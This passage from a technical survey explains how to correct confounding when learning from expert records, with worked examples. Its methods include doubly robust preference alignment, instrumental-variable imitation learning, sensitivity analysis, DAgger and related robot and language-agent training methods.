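estimate = average of [ m(X) + Z(Y − m(X)) / π(X) ]

The first part is the prediction. The second takes the errors of that prediction in the recorded cases and reweights them to represent everyone.

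Suppose we use a crude prediction of 15% for each of the strict judge's defendants. Among released people with no earlier missed dates, it predicts 75 misses when there were 45, an error of −30. Among released people with earlier missed dates, it predicts 30 when there were 60, an error of +30. With weights of 1.2 and 2, the errors add up to −36 + 60 = 24 people, or 2.4 percentage points. Adding this to 15% gives 17.4%, the same as before. If the predictions are correct, at 9% and 30% for the two groups, the errors within each group cancel out, so the estimate is 17.4% even with the wrong weights.

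If both parts are wrong, the estimate is usually wrong too. The method also relies on the same assumptions as reweighting, so it can't account for a judge's private information or for cases that nobody keeps.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply this idea to preference data. The missing cases are comparisons that nobody made, because the chatbot under training writes different answers from the ones people judged. The aim is to estimate how often people would prefer the new chatbot's answers to those of the model that wrote the recorded ones, called the reference policy. One ingredient, g, predicts which of two answers a person will choose. The other is a weight:

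w(y, x) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

It is the chance that the new chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, divided by the chance that the reference policy does. Let Z now be 1 if the person chose the first of two recorded answers, y₁, and 0 if they chose the second, y₂. The estimate is:

g's prediction for the new answers + average of ½ [w(y₁, x) − w(y₂, x)] × (Z − g(x, y₁, y₂))

Suppose the reference policy writes a long answer 20% of the time and a short one otherwise, while the new chatbot writes a long one 80% of the time. People choose a long answer over a short one in 60% of cases and are indifferent between two of the same length. The new chatbot should therefore beat the reference policy 56% of the time, but a preference model that wrongly assigns even odds to every pair predicts 50%. To correct this, each answer is weighted by how likely the new chatbot is to write one of that length,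 divided by how likely the reference policy is, which gives 4 for a long answer and 0.25 for a short one. Long and short answers meet in 32% of the recorded pairs, and in those pairs the model's prediction for the long answer is 0.1 too low. The correction is half of 0.32 × 3.75 × 0.1, where 3.75 is the difference between the weights. This adds 6 percentage points and brings the prediction to the correct 56%.

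Because of this property, the method doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula if the weights are correct. Xu and colleagues then train the chatbot to maximise the estimate while staying close to the reference policy, and report better results than standard methods. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency had earlier proposed a doubly robust method for clicks and votes, but it needed a numerical outcome for each text instead of a comparison.

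The weights are hard to use in practice. If the new chatbot is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each word of a 100-word answer, the weight for that answer is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. Xu and colleagues cap large weights to keep training stable, which weakens the guarantee. Developers know the reference policy exactly if they generated the answers with their own model. Public datasets often mix answers from many models, so developers who use them have to estimate the reference policy.

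### What developers could log

A court can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done, but an AI developer who filters a model's attempts has seen every one of them before deleting any. The gambling example shows how little it takes to preserve the information. Out of 100 gambles, 50 paid 1 and the other 50 averaged −6. A developer who keeps only the wins sees an average of 1. A developer who keeps all the wins and a random tenth of the losses, and writes down that fraction, has 50 wins and 5 losses. Counting each loss ten times gives:

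(50 × 1 + 5 × 10 × (−6)) / 100 = −2.5

This is the true average if the five losses are typical. The chance of keeping an attempt depends on its outcome, which is harmless as long as that chance is known and never zero. Five losses are a small sample, so a developer who worries about rare disasters should keep a larger share of the worst losses.

Cloning a policy from the reweighted attempts doesn't help, because the policy copies the original mixture of actions, including the gambles. Developers would instead have to use the weights to estimate the average result of each action, and then favour the actions with better averages.

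A second advantage of logging a model's own attempts is that developers can store everything the model received as input, along with the probability it gave to each action. The choice then depends only on recorded information and a random draw, which guarantees the assumption that judges violate when they respond to a defendant's unrecorded demeanour. Over a long task, however, the probabilities of the individual actions are multiplied together, and the weights become as unwieldy as those for long answers.

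Demonstrations by people fall in between. A company that pays operators to control robots can't record what they notice, but it can stop them from deleting botched runs without logging them. It can also randomly assign the runs to reviewers, as in the Heckman example, at almost no cost. Ding found that developers routinely discard agents' failed runs, which suggests that much of this information is currently lost.

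Correction is unlikely to work for archives that people made for other purposes. Published code and textbook solutions don't record how many drafts were abandoned, let alone how likely each draft was to survive. Without that count, researchers can't even calculate bounds, and a larger archive of the same kind would still lack it.

Correction also depends on how consistent the experts were. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models companies that train an algorithm on past hiring decisions. Inconsistent recruiters sometimes interview people they would normally reject, which reveals how such candidates perform. The algorithm can therefore correct the recruiters' biases only if their decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise, it reproduces or worsens them. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead treat consistency as a sign that experts know the answer. Either view can be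 correct, but a developer can't tell which one applies from a record in which experts always make the same choice.

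## Using variation the expert did not choose

An expert's record is most informative about an action's effects when something other than the expert's judgement led to the action. One example is the lottery that assigns some defendants to strict judges and others to lenient ones. Economists call such a source of variation an instrument, and some researchers have looked for instruments in demonstrations.

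### How an instrument works

Suppose people operate robot arms by remote control, and a developer wants to know whether moving slowly makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Operators slow down for difficult objects, but nobody records which objects are difficult. During a randomly chosen half of the shifts, the operator's screen shows a reminder to move slowly.

| Shifts | Attempts | Slow attempts | Successes |
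|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 1,000 | 300 | 630 |
| With the reminder | 1,000 | 700 | 670 |

Suppose half of the objects are hard, and moving slowly raises the success rate from 40% to 50% on hard objects and from 80% to 90% on easy ones. The true effect of moving slowly is +10 percentage points. But hard objects account for 80% of the slow attempts and 20% of the fast ones, so over all 2,000 attempts, 58% of the slow ones succeed, compared with 72% of the fast ones. An ordinary regression of success on speed therefore estimates the effect of moving slowly as −14 points.

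The reminder can correct this if it meets two conditions:

- **Relevance:** it changes how often operators move slowly.
- **Exclusion:** it is linked to success in no other way. It must not affect success directly, and nothing may influence both the reminder and success.

The usual calculation is two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts the share of slow attempts from the reminder alone, which gives 30% without it and 70% with it. The second stage regresses success on this prediction. The prediction carries no information about difficulty, because the lottery gave both kinds of shift the same mix of objects. With a single yes-or-no instrument, the two stages reduce to one division:

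effect of moving slowly = (0.67 − 0.63) / (0.70 − 0.30) = +0.10

The division also magnifies errors. If the reminder made operators more careful in general, and that alone added one point to the success rate, the estimate would rise from 10 to 12.5 points. If the reminder had changed the share of slow attempts by only 4 points instead of 40, that one point would add 25 points to the estimate. The division magnifies chance differences too. With 2,000 attempts, the estimate of 10 points has a standard error of about 5.

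The estimate applies only to the attempts in which the reminder changed the operator's speed, here 200 with hard objects and 200 with easy ones. It is an average over both groups, so it would still be 10 points if moving slowly added 20 points on hard objects and nothing on easy ones.

### Wind in the recording

A clone instead needs to learn how the expert's action depends on the situation, so the situation is now the suspected cause and the action is the result. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot trying to fly a drone straight in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the drone to the left and, because it is still blowing, also shifts the next recorded action to the left. A clone can learn from this that a drone on the left should go further left. The lasting cost changes in the airline example caused the same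 kind of error.

Let s be the drone's position, a the recorded action, π the pilot's intended response and u a gust that affects two actions in a row. T describes how the drone moves:

s_t = T(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

a_t = π(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1}

The gust u_{t−1} causes the problem because it is part of both the previous action, which determined the drone's current position, and the current action. The drone reached its previous position, s_{t−1}, before that gust began, so s_{t−1} is unrelated to both gusts in the current action. The previous position also helps determine the current one, and the pilot responds only to the current position, so s_{t−1} meets both conditions for an instrument.

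Suppose each action moves the drone by the recorded number of metres, the pilot always tries to undo half of the error, and the gusts are independent with a standard deviation of one metre. Over a long flight, positive numbers meaning left, the averages are:

| Moments selected | Current position | Recorded action | Action per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone is 4 m left now | 4 m | −1 m | −0.25 |
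| Drone was 4 m left one step ago | 3 m | −1.5 m | −0.5 |

Cloning uses the first row and learns to undo only a quarter of the error, because a drone far to the left was often pushed there by a gust that is still blowing. The second row gives the pilot's true response. When both fly in the same wind, the pilot is typically 2 metres from the line and the clone 2.8 metres.

Swamy and colleagues present two algorithms for nonlinear relationships. DoubIL needs a simulator. It first trains an ordinary clone, then lets the clone act for one step from each recorded position. The simulated next position doesn't contain the particular gust in the recorded next action, so a second policy can learn from that position paired with that action. ResiduIL needs only the recordings. It trains the policy against a second network, which is trained to predict the policy's errors from the previous position. When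 the second network can no longer predict them, the errors are unrelated to the instrument, as they should be.

The researchers tested both algorithms on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated robots, adding noise that carried over from one action to the next. Both algorithms reproduced the expert's intended actions more closely than cloning did, and with enough demonstrations they nearly matched the expert's performance on the two robots. The noise had exactly the form the algorithms assume, so the results are weak evidence of how well the algorithms would handle real wind.

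The difference between a corrected policy and an ordinary clone also gives an estimate of the disturbance. When the drone is 4 metres to the left, the clone moves it 1 metre to the right and the corrected policy moves it 2 metres, so the wind must have been adding an average of 1 metre to the left. A large difference suggests lasting noise, if the instrument is valid.

This remedy doesn't apply to every failure of imitation. Swamy and colleagues note that the brake-light experiments by de Haan and colleagues contained no hidden confounder, because the learner could see everything that had influenced the expert.

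### How long the disturbance may last

*Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) contrasts this method with econometrics, where papers argue at length that an instrument is valid. In this method, "the arrow of time gives us an instrument for free", but only if we know when the disturbance ends. If each gust affects m actions in a row, the most recent valid position is m − 1 steps back.

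Suppose each gust in the drone example lasts for three actions instead of two. Using the previous position as the instrument now gives a response of −0.34, which is closer to the true response of −0.5 than cloning's −0.16, but still wrong. Using the position two steps back gives −0.5, but that position is a weaker instrument because its correlation with the current position is 0.56, compared with 0.75 for the previous position when gusts lasted two actions. If the disturbance lasts for the whole recording, as with a misaligned steering wheel, no past state is a valid instrument.

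DML-IL, the method by Shao and colleagues that did best in the ticket-pricing and robot tests described earlier, allows for longer disturbances. Its policy uses the whole history h_t and not just the current state. If noise is independent after k steps, the policy should satisfy:

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

The policy's errors should average to zero for any history that ended k steps ago. One network learns to generate the latest k steps from the older history. The policy then trains on these generated steps, which don't contain the particular noise in the recorded action. The older history serves as the instrument and also gives some information about what the expert knew.

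The user has to supply k and generally can't confirm it from the recordings. A guess that is too high leaves the instrument valid but weaker. To test guesses that are too low, Shao and colleagues created noise that lasted 10 steps and ran the algorithm with a shorter duration. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert without noise gets 1.

| Assumed duration | Running robot | Ticket pricing |
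|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The robot tolerated a moderate error and then lost half its score between 6 steps and 5. Results on ticket pricing got worse with every step. Developers therefore can't rely on a fixed safety margin, and guessing too high is better than guessing too low, at least until the instrument becomes too weak. The choice of algorithm matters as well. Two other instrumental-variable methods failed to learn good policies for a four-legged robot, although one of them did well on ticket pricing.

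Both groups also assume that the noise is added to the expert's action, which is reasonable for wind or costs. Swamy and colleagues list intensive care as another possible use, with unrecorded illnesses as the noise, but Shao and colleagues warn that confounding in healthcare is typically not additive. Without the assumption of additive noise, such data can usually only bound the expert's policy.

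### Testing whether a past state is valid

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to find the right lag from the recordings themselves. Their method, C2L, works through past states in three steps:

1. Take a past state and use it as an instrument to estimate how the expert responds to the current state.
2. Subtract the estimated response from the recorded action. What remains should be noise.
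3. Test whether this remainder is independent of the past state. If it is, accept the state as an instrument. If not, discard it and try another.

If the instrument is valid, the remainder contains only noise unrelated to the past state. Otherwise, the estimated response is wrong and part of the current state is left in the remainder, which usually makes the remainder depend on the past state.

The researchers prove that the test cannot rule out any past state when all relationships are linear and all noise follows a bell curve. The estimate in step 1 always makes the remainder uncorrelated with the past state, and under these conditions uncorrelated quantities are also independent, so every past state passes. In the drone example with three-action gusts, the previous position would pass the test and give the wrong answer of −0.34.

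Zeng and colleagues tested C2L on the same lunar lander and two robots, with disturbances lasting 3 to 7 steps, seven shapes of noise, and 10 to 50 demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, C2L picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time in every setting and about 90% of the time on the robots. Policies trained with the chosen instrument did better than cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL, especially when demonstrations were few. The comparison with DoubIL and ResiduIL favored C2L, because both use the previous state as the instrument by default and the disturbances lasted too long for that state to be valid. C2L's test also passes a state whenever it fails to detect dependence, so with little data it may accept a state that is too recent.

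A developer could also estimate the response at several lags. When gusts last three actions, using positions one, two and three steps back gives estimates of −0.34, −0.5 and −0.5. The estimates stop changing once the lag is long enough, and this check works even where C2L's test can't detect the problem. But agreement between lags doesn't prove the estimate is right, because a wind that blows for the whole flight would bias every lag.

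Another approach uses a causal diagram, like those in the motorway example, instead of instruments. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot in a maze whose compass is disturbed by the wind. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations but misleads the robot when the wind changes. Given the diagram, the paper's method selects position, joint angles and speeds as inputs to the policy and excludes the compass.

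Earlier methods of this kind did poorly on long tasks. A clone with the right inputs reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71% in a large one, and 31% when a humanoid robot had to walk through a maze. The new algorithms, which also let the policy practise in the simulator, averaged 90% across all tasks, while methods that ignored the diagram almost always failed. The researchers designed the disturbances, so they knew the diagram. Their shortcut for long tasks assumes that influences fade within a fixed number of steps, so Tagor and colleagues also need to know something about how long influences last.

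### Rule changes, thresholds and comparisons over time

Instruments can also come from outside the recording. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes what people do in a way that resembles random assignment. For example, a new rule can force experts to act against their habits, which reveals the results of actions they would normally avoid. Some chess tournaments forbid players to agree a draw in the opening phase, so grandmasters have to play on in level positions where they would otherwise have agreed one.

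Comparing those tournaments with others would be risky, because organisers who ban early draws may also invite more aggressive players. Difference-in-differences reduces this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose one warehouse orders its robot operators to move slowly from March onwards and another doesn't.

| Success rate | Before March | After March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
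| Warehouse with the rule | 70% | 78% | +8 |
| Warehouse without it | 72% | 75% | +3 |

The rule's effect is 8 − 3 = 5 points. If the share of slow attempts rose by 50 points more in the warehouse with the rule than in the other, moving slowly adds 5/0.5 = 10 points. This assumes that both warehouses would have improved equally without the rule. The developer can check whether they improved equally in earlier months, but a new gripper arriving in March would still distort the comparison.

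Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a threshold. Suppose the control software forces slow movement for any object over 5 kilograms. Objects of 4.9 and 5.1 kilograms are almost equally difficult to handle. If the share of slow attempts jumps from 30% to 100% at the threshold and the success rate rises from 74% to 81%, then moving slowly raises the success rate by 10 percentage points (7 divided by 0.7). This estimate applies only to objects that weigh about 5 kilograms, and it would be wrong if operators removed items from a load to keep it under the limit.

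All three examples measure the effect of an action, but a similar event could show a clone what causes the expert's action. Drivers whose dashboard brake light has burnt out still brake for pedestrians, so recordings from their cars would show that the light isn't the reason for braking.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a proposal by Liao and colleagues for deciding which newborns to admit to intensive care. Doctors respond to signs of illness that are missing from the data, so the proposal uses the family's travel time to a specialist hospital as an instrument. Travel time affects referrals, but a valid instrument must also affect the baby's health only through admission (the exclusion condition). A long journey may violate this condition by delaying treatment.

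It is unclear whether anyone has trained a robot or driving policy using a rule change or a threshold as the instrument. DoubIL, ResiduIL, DML-IL and C2L all take their instruments from earlier in the same recording, and their tests all used noise that researchers had added in simulators. A company with many sites could try using rule changes cheaply because safety rules and software limits change often, but it would need to log the date and place of each change.

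### Instruments for reward models

A reward model that gives weight to length or format makes the same kind of error as the ordinary regression in the robot-arm example. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an instrument that affects people's preferences only by changing the quality of a response. The paper suggests randomly assigned templates that constrain an answer's format independently of its content.

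This example doesn't satisfy its own conditions. A template that changes only the format fails relevance because it doesn't affect quality. If it also changes quality, people may still respond to the format, in which case it fails exclusion. Suppose one point of quality raises approval by 3 percentage points, and bullet points raise it by 5 whatever the content. A template that adds bullet points and improves quality by half a point then raises approval by 6.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.5 gives an estimate of 13 percentage points per point of quality, more than four times the true figure.

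The proposal has not been tested. Fokoué simulates a reward model that wrongly gives weight to length, but corrects it with a different method, which removes the part that length predicts from both quality and preference. The formula would also need a measure of quality for each answer, and developers train reward models largely because they lack such a measure.

Developers could still use random templates to measure how much people like a format for its own sake, and random padding to do the same for length. Other instruments might affect quality more directly. For example, developers could let a chatbot use a search engine for a random half of its answers, which should make those answers more accurate. But those answers would probably also be longer and contain more citations, and people may like citations that they never check. To separate the effects of accuracy, length and citations,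 developers would need at least three instruments that change them in different proportions.

The exclusion restriction is hard to defend for text because one change usually alters several features that readers notice. The most credible exceptions are small edits, such as replacing a correct date with a wrong one of the same length. But developers who make such edits are randomising accuracy itself, so they don't need an instrument. Instruments make more sense for old records of clicks and votes, where nobody can rerun the choice, but the variation still has to affect the wording alone. For example, an editor who prefers sensational headlines would be a poor instrument if that editor also picked the stories.

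### When no instrument exists

Without an instrument, developers can still use sensitivity analysis, as the bail researchers did, to find out how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change their conclusion. In the robot example, a simple version is:

error = (gap in the share of hard objects) × (cost of a hard object)

Suppose the developer has no reminder data, only the finding that slow attempts succeed 14 percentage points less often. If a hard object lowers success by 40 points, the entire difference would be explained if the share of attempts with hard objects were 35 points higher among slow attempts than among the others. The developer may not know that the true gap is 60 points, but anyone who has watched the operators would find 35 plausible. The finding is therefore too fragile to justify making a robot move faster.

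Researchers often express the strength of a hidden factor as an odds ratio, written Γ. The odds that operators choose to move slowly are 4 to 1 for hard objects and 1 to 4 for easy ones, so Γ is 16. If Γ is 1, the hidden factor has no influence on the choice. The analyst calculates the best and worst results consistent with each value of Γ and reports the value at which the recommendation changes.

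Long tasks make it much harder to bound the effect of a hidden factor. If the factor can change the odds of each decision by up to 1.5 times (Γ = 1.5), it can change the odds of a particular sequence of ten decisions by up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 times. The survey describes work by Namkoong and colleagues on treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and on a trial with autistic children. Some comparisons between treatment policies held up even with Γ above 5 when only one decision could be confounded, but the bounds became uninformative at a Γ of about 1.5 when every decision could be.

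A method by Bruns-Smith keeps the calculation manageable by subtracting a worst-case penalty from the estimated value of each action. Applied to sepsis records with the limit on the odds ratio set between 1.4 and 2.5, it recommended less fluid and more use of drugs that raise blood pressure, in line with earlier clinical reviews. But it assumes that the hidden factor depends only on the current recorded state, with nothing else carried over from the past. This rules out a lasting wind, or a chronic illness that the doctor knows about and the record omits.

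## Letting the learner act and asking the expert again

A developer who can run the policy can break a false link without waiting for a brake light to burn out. Once the policy is driving, the dashboard light reflects the policy's own recent braking rather than a skilled driver's.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and ten pedestrians. The driver spends 20 frames braking for each pedestrian, and the light is on in 190 of those 200 frames and in no others. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on disagrees with the driver in 10 frames. A policy that brakes for pedestrians but starts slightly early disagrees in 20, so training favours the policy that follows the light. On a test track with ten dummies, that policy never brakes and hits all ten.

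Statistical methods for finding causes in records can fail on this kind of data. de Haan and colleagues tried a standard test on their MountainCar recordings, where the misleading input was the expert's previous action. The test measures how much information each input adds about the next action once the previous state and action are known. It gave 0.013 and 0.019 bits for the two true causes and 0.027 for the misleading input, which suggests that none of them matters. MountainCar involves no chance, so the previous state and action completely determine the current state, and even a true cause adds no information.

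### Labelling the situations the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, presented DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in a loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
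4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

On the test track, the expert marks "brake" in 200 frames where the light is off. A policy that follows the light now differs from the expert in 210 of 2,000 frames, while one that watches for pedestrians differs in 40. But one round isn't enough, because a policy that brakes both for pedestrians and whenever the light is on fits the 2,000 frames at least as well as one that ignores the light. The policy that uses both cues stops for the first dummy and stays stopped after the dummy has gone, because its own braking keeps the light on. In the next round the expert marks those frames "go", and the light stops being a good predictor.

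DAgger also stops small errors from compounding. Let T be the number of steps in a task and ε the policy's error rate per step. The extra cost compared with the expert is at most:

Cloning: T²ε

DAgger: uTε, plus a constant

For cloning, ε is the error rate in situations the expert reached. Suppose it is 0.1% and the task has 100 steps. A first mistake can come at any step, and in the worst case the clone gets every remaining step wrong, which is 50 steps on average. That makes about 100 × 0.001 × 50 = 5 mistakes per run. A task twice as long would lead to about 20.

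For DAgger, ε is the error rate in situations that the policies themselves reached, so it includes errors made after earlier mistakes. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, the extra penalty in the same task is 0.3, and doubling the task's length only doubles it. This benefit depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong step sends a robot over a cliff, u is as large as T and the guarantee is no better than for cloning. DAgger's ε may also be higher than the clone's, because one policy has to handle a wider range of situations.

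Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a person supplying the correct steering. More laps of expert driving did not help the clone, because the laps were nearly identical and included no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, while policies trained with DAgger learned to get free. The inputs included Mario's last six actions, so copying those actions may have contributed to the clone's trouble, although Ross and colleagues attribute it to situations missing from the expert's demonstrations.

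### Finding the true causes by trial

DAgger can need many labels. De Haan and colleagues found that when the misleading input was present, DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to score about as well as an ordinary clone without that input. Their own method uses trials only to decide which inputs the policy should rely on.

They first train a single network that can act on any subset of the inputs. For each training example they hide a random selection of inputs, and they also tell the network which ones are hidden. The result is a separate policy for every possible set of causes. They then search for the right set:

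1. Choose a set of inputs at random, favouring inputs that have done well so far.
2. Let the policy for that set act for one episode, and record the total reward.
3. Use linear regression on all the episodes so far to estimate how much each input raises or lowers the reward.
4. Repeat, and finally keep the inputs that raise it.

The driving example has two inputs and four sets. Suppose the reward is the number of dummies, out of ten, that the car passes safely.

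| | Light visible | Light hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians visible | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrians hidden | 0 | 0 |

Seeing pedestrians raises the average from 0 to 5, and seeing the light lowers it from 4.5 to 0.5, so the search keeps the pedestrians and drops the light. With 30 inputs, there are about a billion possible sets of inputs, too many to try them all. The regression makes the search feasible, on the assumption that the effects of the inputs roughly add up.

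On MountainCar and Hopper, this search identified the true causes and closed most of the gap within tens of episodes. De Haan and colleagues compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards the learner for behaviour that a classifier mistakes for the expert's. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. The misleading input made no significant difference to GAIL, presumably because the learner acts throughout training and gets feedback on where its behaviour departs from the expert's. However, GAIL never did better than chance on the Atari games.

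For those games, de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Compression alone lowered the scores somewhat. With the compressed images, the search did as well on Pong and UpNDown as a clone that never saw the misleading digit, and it improved the scores on Enduro.

A second version replaces the reward with questions to the expert. The researchers run a mixture of the policies to collect situations, then ask the expert only about those where the policies disagree most. They then favour the sets of inputs whose policies match the expert's answers. On MountainCar and Hopper, this did better than DAgger with the same number of questions, but it closed only part of the gap. It didn't work on the Atari games. The researchers suggest that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for scoring well. For example, a policy could match the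 expert in nearly every frame of Pong and still miss the ball.

Both versions need inputs that separate causes from everything else. De Haan and colleagues tested this by mixing MountainCar's three inputs so that each contained a little of the others. The average reward fell from −137 to −145 when they searched by trial, and from −140 to −165 when they asked the expert. A camera image mixes its contents in the same way, so the method then depends on how well the compression network separates them.

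### Randomising only the start

The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) only requires developers to choose the starting state of each demonstration at random. It doesn't need a reward or a second session with the expert. Later in a run, almost everything in view is correlated because the same earlier events influenced it. No earlier events influence a randomly chosen starting state, so anything that correlates with it must be one of its effects.

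For each input in the first frame, their algorithm looks for a part of the starting state that is statistically related to both that input and one of the expert's first few actions. If it finds none, it hides the input from the policy.

Suppose engineers place the car at a random distance from a pedestrian before each recording, and the brake light still shows what the car was doing before they placed it. The pedestrian's size in the image and the driver's braking both depend on the distance, so the algorithm keeps the pedestrian. The light doesn't depend on the distance, so the algorithm hides it. If drivers were already braking for nearby pedestrians when the recordings began, the light would also depend on the distance, and the algorithm would keep it.

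Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm almost never hides an input that the expert uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert responds only to the real state of the system and follows the same rule throughout. The algorithm can still keep inputs that the expert ignores. For example, it would keep a pedestrian's shadow even if drivers ignore shadows, because the shadow moves with the pedestrian.

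The researchers tested the method on a cart balancing a pole and on a two-jointed arm reaching for a target. A coloured square or a moving dot in the corner of each image revealed the expert's previous action. They used 1,000 expert runs for the cart and 2,000 for the arm, plus thousands of random runs to train the compression network. In both tasks the method did much better than ordinary cloning. On the cart it performed almost as well as a clone trained on images in which the researchers had covered the corner by hand. On the arm it still fell short of such a clone, probably because the compression network had not separated the dot cleanly from the rest of the image.

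### Having the demonstrator mark what matters

People who give demonstrations usually have some idea what they are paying attention to, and a developer can ask them to indicate it. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup. If a bowl always stands 20 centimetres to the left of the cup, "go to the cup" and "go 20 centimetres to the right of the bowl" produce identical actions, so more demonstrations in the same kitchen won't distinguish them.

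In their method, the demonstrator sticks small printed markers on the important objects and names objects aloud while guiding the robot. Training then has two stages:

1. The robot learns from images in which software has blacked out everything except the marked and named objects. Part of its network also has to reproduce the positions of the markers.
2. A second network learns to extract the same information from the full images, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech.

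In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations but could be anywhere in the tests. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the centre, while five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of this advantage may come from extra images of randomly arranged scenes, which most of the other methods did not use. These images showed no expert actions but included the block's position.

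Dai and colleagues also used a real robot arm, with 10 or 20 demonstrations per task. In the demonstrations for one task, a yellow cup always stood behind the button that the robot had to press. The researchers moved the cup for the tests. CIVIL did better than two alternatives on all four tasks.

Ten volunteers then taught the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, each gave an average of about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. The researchers trained one policy on seven minutes of each kind. The policy trained with markers and speech succeeded in over 77% of trials, compared with about 40% for ordinary cloning. Eight of the volunteers had worked with robots before, so newcomers might find the markers harder to use.

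The method relies on the demonstrator's judgment, just as training reward models on raters' reasons relies on the raters' judgment. Dai and colleagues warn that people may forget an important object or name an irrelevant one. Forgetting an important object is the more serious mistake, because the first stage then blacks it out.

### Correcting a robot while it works

Many robot developers now collect corrections by letting an operator take over when the robot is about to fail. The operator acts in the real situation, which is easier than labelling recorded frames afterwards. But corrections can also introduce a false link. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* examines a common design in which a large model stays fixed and a small network learns to add a correction to each of the large model's movements.

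Suppose the large model would move the gripper 3 centimetres to the right, but the operator moves it 1 centimetre. The small network should then learn a correction of −2 centimetres. If it receives the planned 3 centimetres as an input, it can learn to predict the operator's 1 centimetre from the camera image and subtract the 3. The paper proves that training on corrections is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, however much data there is. Such a clone might still work well with a huge number of takeovers, but with only a few, a small network has to learn the whole movement in the situations where the large model failed.

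The remedy is to withhold the planned movement from the small network. On a real plug-insertion task, two hours of human data raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. This was a better result than either HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger that uses takeovers, or HIL-SERL, which combines takeovers with reinforcement learning, achieved.

### Learning from the consequences of one's own actions

Language model agents can often try things out cheaply, but nobody may be available to correct them and many websites give no clear sign of success. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, therefore use only the results of the agent's actions. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the agent proposes several other actions, carries them out and records what happens, such as an error message after entering an invalid date. The researchers use these records in two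 ways:

- **World modelling:** the agent first learns to predict the result of each action, and then learns to imitate the expert.
- **Self-reflection:** the agent compares the results and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the action.

The agent chooses its alternative actions using only what it can see, so the records of those actions and their results don't have the hidden confounders found in expert data. They can be used to estimate P(result | do(action)), the probability of a result if the agent is made to take a given action.

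Across eight sets of tasks and three small models, both methods beat imitation alone every time. These are some of the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Household tasks in text | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Travel planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Using realistic websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

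Comparisons with other methods suggest that it was important for the model to see the results of its alternative actions. When it instead wrote explanations of the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, training on those explanations cut its success rate on the shopping task from 47.3% to 25.0%. Training it to prefer the expert's actions to its own alternatives, without showing it the alternatives' results, raised the rate to only 53.1% and soon became unstable. On the same task, training on an eighth of the demonstrations and the model's own trials beat imitation with all the demonstrations.

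Self-reflection assumes that the expert's action was the best one. Zhang and colleagues found that the method worked best with two to four alternatives per step, because larger sets sometimes included actions that would also have succeeded.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Where a reward is available, developers commonly train by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. Imitation gives the policy enough skill to earn some reward, and reinforcement learning then tests whether its habits earn reward. Zhang and colleagues compared starting points for reinforcement learning on three of their tasks. Language models that skipped imitation trained unstably and ended up performing worst. Models that had first learned from their own trials did better than models that had only imitated.

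Robot developers report similar benefits. According to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier work found that vision-language-action models trained with reinforcement learning handled unfamiliar objects, instructions and movements much better than those trained by imitation, but the training required far more resources. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in simulated traffic reduced a driving policy's collisions and helped it complete more scenarios. The developer ran this comparison in its own simulator, so it is weaker evidence about real roads.

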